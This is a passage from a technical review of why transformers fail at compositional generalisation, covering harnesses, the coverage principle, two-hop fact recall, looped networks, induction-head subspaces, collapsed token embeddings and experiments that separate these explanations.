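Current models usually plan their own written steps, but don't always write enough of them. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put several problems into one prompt. No answer depended on another, so this tests a different kind of composition from g(f(x)). For each model, they selected problems that it had solved in all three attempts when given each one alone.

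On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when ten of these problems shared a prompt. The smaller open models mostly lost more. The context window was not the cause, since nearly all responses fitted within it. Instead, the models wrote less about each problem. With k problems in the prompt, the reasoning for each one shrank to roughly

k^m

times its original length, with a median m of −0.54. With ten problems, that leaves about 29%. All problems lost a similar share, but those that needed long reasoning suffered most. When Li and colleagues cut the reasoning short by force, the same kinds of problems failed, which supports their explanation.

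This is a failure of the whole system rather than of a single pass, because the model can solve every problem and has room to do so. The failure also depends on the load. Claude Opus 5 scored 88.7% with six problems per prompt, drawn from the full set of science questions, and 89.5% when it answered them one at a time.

### Leaving the composition to a program

With written reasoning and tools, frontier models now do far more than their single-pass scores suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests long tasks on a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The model makes a great many passes in that time, and the software around it helps decide what each pass receives.

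That software is called a harness. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that a good harness can break an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. In their main example, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), the harness stores a long input outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each to a fresh model call, and combines the answers. Each call receives a short, ordinary prompt, even if the whole input is longer than any in training.

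Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The model often did better on the training tasks without a harness than with one, but it improved less on the long tasks. With the RLM, scores on long tasks rose closely in line with those on short tasks. The training also carried over to new subjects, for example from finding texts with a similar style to finding similar mathematics problems.

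A comparison with simpler harnesses helps explain the result. A harness that could run code but not call further models did well when code alone could solve the task, such as following links in a graph, but did poorly when the task required reading and judging each piece of text. The RLM could both run code and call further models. On a task where Zhang and colleagues could check the individual calls, the calls were about as accurate on long inputs as on short ones.

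Most of the generalisation to longer inputs therefore comes from ordinary code. A loop over the pieces works for 10 pieces or 10,000, so the transformer inside each call doesn't have to handle the extra length. This makes the system more reliable, but it doesn't show that the network itself has learned a mechanism that works on long inputs. The model still has to write the right program. With a third harness, it learned to write code that read only fixed parts of the data, which was enough for short inputs but failed on long ones. This is a shortcut like those in the small networks, but here anyone can find it by reading the code.

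## Competing explanations of the failures

Researchers cannot read a transformer's weights the way they read a program's code, so when a network fails on a new combination, they have to infer the cause. Some proposed explanations concern the training data, and others concern what one layer passes to the next. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues that it may be too early to blame the transformer architecture itself. Most studies of new sentence structures use variants of a single task, and researchers have not found a deficiency inside the networks that would show the architecture is at fault.

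### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Suppose a network has to learn a function of three tokens. One step turns the first two tokens into a hidden intermediate value, and another step combines this value with the third token. Both steps follow arbitrary tables, and the network sees only inputs and final answers:

| Input | Answer | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| a b p | 7 | Yes |
| c d p | 7 | Yes |
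| a b q | 2 | Yes |
| c d q | 2 | No, but a swap leads to it |
| c d r | 5 | No, and no swap leads to it |

Because "a b" and "c d" give the same answer when followed by p, the network may treat them as interchangeable. It can then answer "c d q" by analogy with "a b q". It has no basis for answering "c d r", since no training example ends in r.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2026) turns this idea into a definition. Two fragments in the same positions are functionally k-equivalent if they occur in at least k shared contexts in the training data and the answers agree in every one of them. Two inputs are linked if they differ only by a swap of such fragments. The k-coverage of the training data is the set of all inputs connected to a training example by a chain of these links. In the table, "a b" and "c d" are 1-equivalent,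 which is only weak evidence that they share a hidden value, because with 50 possible answers, two fragments with different hidden values would still agree in about one context in 50 by chance.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gave the idea its name. The principle holds that a learner that relies only on such swaps cannot generalise reliably outside its coverage. This is almost true by definition, so the main question is how much transformers rely on swaps.

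Chang and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on random tables, which have no arithmetic or other regularity to exploit. With 50 tokens and 5,000 training examples, the 1-coverage already included every test input made of familiar steps, but this coverage was not enough in practice. In a network trained on 10,000 examples, inputs supported by more shared contexts reached high accuracy much sooner, and those supported by few still had lower accuracy after very long training.

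The network's vectors showed the same pattern. Chang and colleagues measured how much more similar two fragments' vectors were when the fragments had the same hidden value than when they had different ones. The difference in cosine similarity was 0.28 for test inputs with fewer than three shared contexts, 0.43 for three and 0.50 for more. Outside the coverage it was zero, and accuracy stayed at chance. We can learn little about transformers from this last result, because those inputs used random table entries that never occurred in training, which no learner could know.

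### How much data swapping needs

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner needs if it works only by swapping. With n tokens, the number of training examples it needs to handle all new combinations of familiar steps grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

where k is the number of shared contexts the learner requires. The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2 and close to 2.5 for large k. This much data is always enough, and for k of 2 or more, some tasks really do require it.

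The trained networks came close to this prediction. The measured exponent was 2.26 for a transformer with 96 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion, so both needed almost five times as much data when the number of tokens doubled. A larger network therefore doesn't make up for missing examples, at least on random tables. Mamba, a type of network without attention, had an exponent of 2.00. For three-step tasks, the exponent in transformers rose to 2.58.

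Training the networks to write out the intermediate values reduced the exponent to 1.76 for three steps, and the exponent was 1.80 for five steps. This fits the idea that writing out the steps turns a long chain into separate lookups.

### When one token matters twice

Swapping fragments can fail when a token affects the answer in two ways. In the program "y = x + 1, z = x + y", for example, x affects z both directly and through y. Chang and colleagues built a similar task in which the middle token affects both steps. The fragments "a b" and "c d" are not interchangeable in this task, even if their hidden values are the same, because b and d also affect the second step directly. Only fragments with the same middle token can replace each other.

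This is a better test than an unseen table entry, because a program that computed the hidden value and then applied the second step would pass it easily. The transformer did not generalise fully under ordinary training, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. Much longer training raised accuracy to 96%, but the network then had separate representations of the same hidden value for different middle tokens, which is what we would expect from swapping. Scaling up to 1.5 billion parameters didn't help much. Writing out the steps improved accuracy but did not remove the problem, and the representations still depended partly on the middle token.

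### Generalisation without swaps

Transformers can also generalise without swaps. Chang and colleagues name two ways: using a property of a function, such as addition giving the same result in either order, and reusing the same operation in several places. In the addition task used by Exoo and colleagues, no two numbers behave alike in sums, so swapping cannot lead from known pairs to missing ones, yet their network solved almost all the missing pairs. The coverage principle therefore explains failures only where a network has learned no better method than swapping.

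A related effect can make a network look more capable than it is. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on chains of simple functions and tested them on new chains. Some chains look different but always give the same result, such as "keep the vowels, sort them, return the most frequent letter" and "sort the letters, keep the vowels, return the most frequent letter". A network that has learned one of these chains as a whole can answer the other without combining the individual functions.

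When Pruthi and colleagues removed such overlaps between training and test, the accuracy of networks trained only on final answers fell to almost zero. The split was strict, since they counted two chains as equivalent if their outputs agreed on just 1% of random inputs. Networks trained to write out the intermediate results depended less on overlaps, but they too got worse when functions appeared in positions or adjacent pairings that had been rare in training.

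Chang and colleagues study which parts of an input are interchangeable within one task, whereas Pruthi and colleagues study which whole tasks are the same. Both findings mean that a test of new combinations must exclude more than the exact combinations seen in training. The effect also occurs in pretrained models. Llama 3 8B got better at predicting program outputs when its additional training included chains equivalent to those in the test.

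### Facts that the network cannot use as a second step

Another group of explanations comes from experiments with questions such as "When was Barack's wife born?" The network must first find Michelle, the bridge entity, and then her birth year. It learned these facts in training and stores them in its weights. The prompt contains only the question, so the task differs from looking up variables or facts given in the prompt.

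Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts. For 95% of them, which can be called practised facts, the training data also included two-step questions that used them. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared only by themselves. The researchers then compared an ordinary network with a looped one, which runs the same four layers twice:

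| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network knew all the facts but could not use an isolated one as the second step.

An unstable representation of the bridge entity can explain the early failures, but not the ones that remain. Zhang and colleagues tested this by patching. They took the layer-5 vector for an entity such as Michelle from one fact and put it into a question that reached the same entity through a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, because the network represented the entity differently depending on which fact led to it. Later the answer stayed correct, first with vectors from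 practised facts and then with vectors from isolated ones. These changes coincided with the improvements in the first two rows of the table.

Zhang and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the upper layers. When the network answers a one-step question about Michelle's birth, its lower layers find 1964 and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-step question, the lower layers first have to identify Michelle, so the upper layers have to find the year from an internal vector, which they were never trained to do for isolated facts. In support of this account, a simple linear map from layer 5 predicted the final vector almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions. Accuracy on the failing questions also rose substantially when the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on isolated facts, presented as internal vectors, without any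 two-step questions.

### Looping and the remaining mismatch

Looping lets a transformer reuse the layers that store a fact after it has found the bridge, the entity that links the two steps of a question. Fu and colleagues tested this in a harder setting, with two separate sets of 500 entities. The two-step questions in training covered only one set, so entities in the other had never served as a bridge. A looped transformer scored 71.1% on new questions about the set with two-step training questions, but only 8.3% on the other set.

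The looped network had found the bridge entity in both cases. After the first pass, its output layer gave the right entity a probability of almost 1. But the vector that held the entity pointed in a different direction from the entity's embedding, which is the vector the network receives when the entity appears as an input token. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.33 for the practised set and 0.27 for the isolated set. The layers had learned to look up facts from embeddings, but on the second pass they received this different vector.

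Fu and colleagues then corrected the vector h between the two passes, without training the network any further:

h → (1 − α)h + αe

Here e is the normalised embedding of the entity that h most strongly suggests. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the isolated set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with α around 0.5, it approached 100% on both sets. The correction gets the entity from h, so it adds no new information about the bridge. It only puts the information into a form the layers can use, much as a written step does. The DiscoLoop architecture builds this correction into the network and reaches near-perfect accuracy on both sets.

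### Closing the same gap with different data

It's also possible to close the gap in an ordinary transformer. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the architecture and the two-step questions the same, but showed the network every fact in an additional format. A placeholder token shifted each fact so that its relation, such as "born", was in the position of the second relation in a two-step question. Accuracy on questions made of isolated facts rose from near zero to complete success, though only after long training. The researchers then removed parts of this remedy:

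| Change to the training data | Result on isolated facts |
|---|---|
| All facts in the new format | Complete success |
| New format for isolated facts only | Failure |
| New format for all practised and some isolated facts | Partial success |
| New format for all facts, but no two-step questions | Failure, on practised facts too |

The coverage principle can explain these results if we extend its definition to count single facts as evidence too. Suppose "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both refer to Michelle. If training includes the question of when Malia's mother was born, swapping the two phrases gives the question of when Barack's wife was born, even if the fact about Barack is isolated. But if Michelle's birth year is isolated, no two-step question in training uses it, so there is nothing to swap. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern.

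The new format lets the network learn that "Barack, wife" and the placeholder version of "Michelle" are interchangeable, because the placeholder version and the two-step questions give the same answers for practised facts about Michelle. The network can then transfer the birth year as well. Without practised facts in the new format, or without two-step questions, the training data would never show this equivalence. This explanation fits less well with a result from a larger version of the task, where putting only some of the isolated facts in the new format did not restore generalisation, although swapping should have worked for those facts.

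Training coverage does not fully explain the looped networks' failures. Fu and colleagues' correction raised accuracy from 8.3% to nearly 100% without changing the training data or the weights. The network had already learned what it needed from the training data, and the fault was in how it carried the result of one pass into the next.

These results only partly apply to facts in the prompt. A fact in the weights may be available only in certain layers, but attention heads in any later layer can read information stored at the prompt's tokens. The three-layer network of Guo and colleagues, for example, uses its last layer to find the second link of a chain by attending to the prompt. The mismatch of representations is more likely to affect both kinds of fact, because each lookup in the prompt also has to produce a representation that the next lookup can match.

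### Layers that read in different directions

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) studied such a match in the induction circuit of a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to continue repeated sequences of 10 to 19 tokens. The test sequences were 25 tokens long and used rare tokens as often as common ones.

For the circuit to work, the head in the second layer has to recognise what the head in the first layer wrote. If y is the vector of the token that the first head copied and x is the vector of the current token, the second head's attention score depends on

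xᵀ W_QK W_OV y

where W_OV is the matrix with which the first head writes and W_QK the one with which the second head compares. If the product of the two matrices is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is close to a multiple of xᵀy. It is then high whenever the two tokens are the same, whichever token it is. Suppose there are two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the identity matrix, a token scores 1 with itself and 0 with the other. If the product instead exchanged the two directions, each token would score 0 with itself and 1 with the other, and the head would attend to the wrong place.

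At first, the network learned only which tokens were common. Around step 2,000, the product suddenly developed a strong diagonal, and the main directions the first head writes lined up with those the second head reads. Errors on the new sequences dropped at the same time. When training repeated fewer than about 740 different sequences, the network did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, though it could still memorise them.

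Pretrained models have many heads of both kinds, and Song and colleagues propose that these heads communicate through a shared set of directions, the bridge subspace. They estimated this subspace from the induction heads and edited a quarter of all heads in several models. Accuracy at copying fell sharply when the edited heads could not use these directions, but only slightly when they could use only these directions, which make up about a twentieth of the total in most of the models. Exchanging the comparison matrices among induction heads also did little harm, while replacing them with those of random heads did a lot of harm.

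These edits show that copying depends on the match between layers. They don't show that a mismatch causes pretrained models to fail on new combinations, because the researchers damaged a working mechanism instead of repairing a broken one. In another experiment, removing 50 induction heads hardly affected several models' accuracy on sentences with ordinary names or categories, but greatly reduced it when arbitrary symbols replaced these words. The models apparently have other ways to answer familiar prompts, and depend on induction heads when only the prompt gives the symbols their meaning.

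### New tokens that become indistinguishable

All these explanations assume that the network can tell the symbols apart. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption can fail for tokens that never appear in training. To score each possible next token, a model compares its final vector with a vector for that token, called the unembedding. In many models, the same vector also represents the token as an input. Training starts with random vectors, so all tokens are easy to distinguish at first.

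Whenever the model learns to predict some other token, training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in nearly the same direction, to make them less likely. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, wears away their original differences. For two unused tokens i and j, Lazić and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent changes the distance between their vectors to at most

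(1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × the previous distance

where η is the size of the step, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r limits the length of the model's final vector, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token. As the model learns never to predict them, p approaches zero and the distance shrinks. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and p practically zero, each step multiplies the distance by 0.999. After 5,000 steps, less than 1% of it remains.

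Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences with logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" They trained ten-layer transformers to write out the reasoning, then replaced the letters with tokens that had not appeared in training. The standard network failed even when only one symbol was new, because it had learned never to write that token. Adding an attention head that copies input tokens directly to the output solved this problem if the training data used enough different symbols. But when all the symbols were new, this network also failed, no matter how varied its training data was.

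Keeping all token vectors fixed at their random starting values let the networks handle entirely new symbols. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked if the training data was varied enough or the network had the copying head. This suggests that the collapse of the vectors was an important cause of the failures. However, when the resets stopped after the first 10,000 steps, the vectors of the unused tokens collapsed again, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and most networks with the copying head still solved the problems. Collapse therefore makes failure likely but not inevitable, apparently because the attention in these networks was precise enough to use the small differences that remained.

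Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that their developers left unused. In the 1-billion-parameter version, these tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to one another, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest version on logic problems, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

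This explanation covers few of the failures in earlier sections. The networks that Willkomm and colleagues tested on two functions had been trained on every word in the query. Even the unfamiliar symbols in Smolensky and colleagues' template task had appeared in training as answers, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

### Working out a rule and carrying it out

A network might also fail because it does not separate two steps, inferring the task from the examples and carrying it out. *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* argued for this explanation in 2024, using tasks built from a few independent components. A transformer can in principle represent the solution, but networks trained on only some combinations of components struggled with the rest. They generalised to new combinations only when the researchers added a bottleneck that forced the network to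 infer the task in one part and carry it out in another.

Later work suggests the bottleneck is less essential. Yang and colleagues found separate heads for the two jobs in Llama, which has no built-in bottleneck. In Wessel's patching experiments, smaller models could carry out the rule but had not inferred it strongly enough from few examples.

The same kind of patching could test the two-rule failure. Researchers could copy the network's representation of which function applies first from a query it answers correctly into one it gets wrong. If the network then groups the words correctly, its mistake was in working out the order. If the representation was already right and copying it changes nothing, the network is failing to carry out the steps.

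### Compositional representations without compositional behaviour

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that networks do not represent whole combinations as single, unanalysed units. Such representations would have easily explained why networks fail on new combinations. The paper approximates a network's vectors with a sum of products of item vectors and role vectors, similar to the formula Smolensky and colleagues use for their hand-built transformer. In "cats chase dogs", for instance, "cats" fills the role of subject. Replacing the network's own vectors with those from the formula hardly changed its behaviour.

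They could also use the formula to edit a representation piece by piece. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS then behaved as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edits in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the edits worked 90.3% of the time on average.

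McCoy and colleagues then left certain pairs of items and roles out of the data they used to fit the formula. The formula still usually predicted the network's vectors for these pairs much better than chance, which would be impossible if the network stored each pair as a separate unit. But they withheld the pairs only from the formula, and the network itself may have seen them many times. The test therefore shows how the network represents familiar combinations, but doesn't show how it represents new ones.

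This gap in the evidence may resolve the apparent contradiction with the many studies in which networks fail. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations that occur in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector. According to a well-known finding, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". But word2vec is only a table with one entry for each word, so if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place, however orderly the other vectors were.

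The looped network of Fu and colleagues suggests another way the same contradiction can arise. It represented the bridge entity well enough for the output layer to identify, but not in a form that the layers needing it could use. McCoy and colleagues report a similar effect from training a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model stores at the full stop. On complex sentences, the separate network's accuracy was 71% with GPT-OSS's own vectors and 96% with the cleaner vectors from the formula. A representation can thus have the right structure but still be too imprecise for the layer or network that uses it.

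Researchers could test which explanation is right by withholding a word-role pair from the network's own training, for example by using "hedgehog" only as a subject. They could then replace the network's vector for "hedgehog" as an object with the one the formula predicts. If the network now answers correctly, it originally failed because it didn't build the right representation. If it still fails, its later layers cannot use the representation even when it is well formed.

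### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they describe different parts of the same process. The training data determine what a network has a reason to learn, and the vectors and matrices determine what it can do afterwards. A network that has never used an entity as a bridge, for example, has had no pressure to represent it in a form that the next step can read. Missing coverage would then be the origin of the failure and misaligned vectors its immediate cause. The explanations do predict different results for particular experiments:

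| Explanation | What should repair the failure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | New examples that show two fragments behaving alike | Success without further training on inputs that no swap leads to |
| Misaligned intermediate result | Replacing the vector with a clean one for the same symbol | No improvement after the replacement |
| Mismatched subspaces | Moving a head's output into the directions the next head reads | The next head already attends to the right place |
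| Collapsed tokens | Distinct vectors for the new tokens | The same failure with familiar tokens |
| Rule not inferred | Copying in the rule from a successful run | The right rule is present but the answer stays wrong |

A failure can also have a cause outside this list, such as the blurred order labels in long lists.

A successful remedy does not by itself identify the cause of a failure. On the two-step questions, extra training of the upper layers, looping and a new data format all help with isolated facts. If a failure requires several conditions at once, removing any one of them will repair it. A remedy can also work by creating a new shortcut. Training each bridge entity to predict itself raised accuracy in a simpler version of the two-step task, but Lin and colleagues, who proposed this method, attribute the gain to a direct association between the start and the answer. Venuto and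 Venuto found that the method did not help in their harder version.

The correction by Fu and colleagues is the strongest causal test of the group. It changes one vector in a trained network, adds no information about the bridge, and repairs the failure almost completely. Venuto and Venuto's experiment is a good causal test of the training data because it changes one part at a time, but it doesn't show what changed inside the network. Looping and the 2024 bottleneck are weaker tests because they alter the whole architecture and require new training. Fixing the token vectors prevents their collapse, but it also changes how the rest of the network learns. Lazić and colleagues found that fixing only the symbols' vectors worked less well than fixing all the token vectors, but they could not explain why.

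For symbols defined in the prompt, the closest equivalent is the small correction that Jin and colleagues trained on chains of assignments. Its success suggests that the model needed its vectors in a slightly different form. But because the correction was trained, it is weaker evidence than a replacement researchers can calculate in advance.
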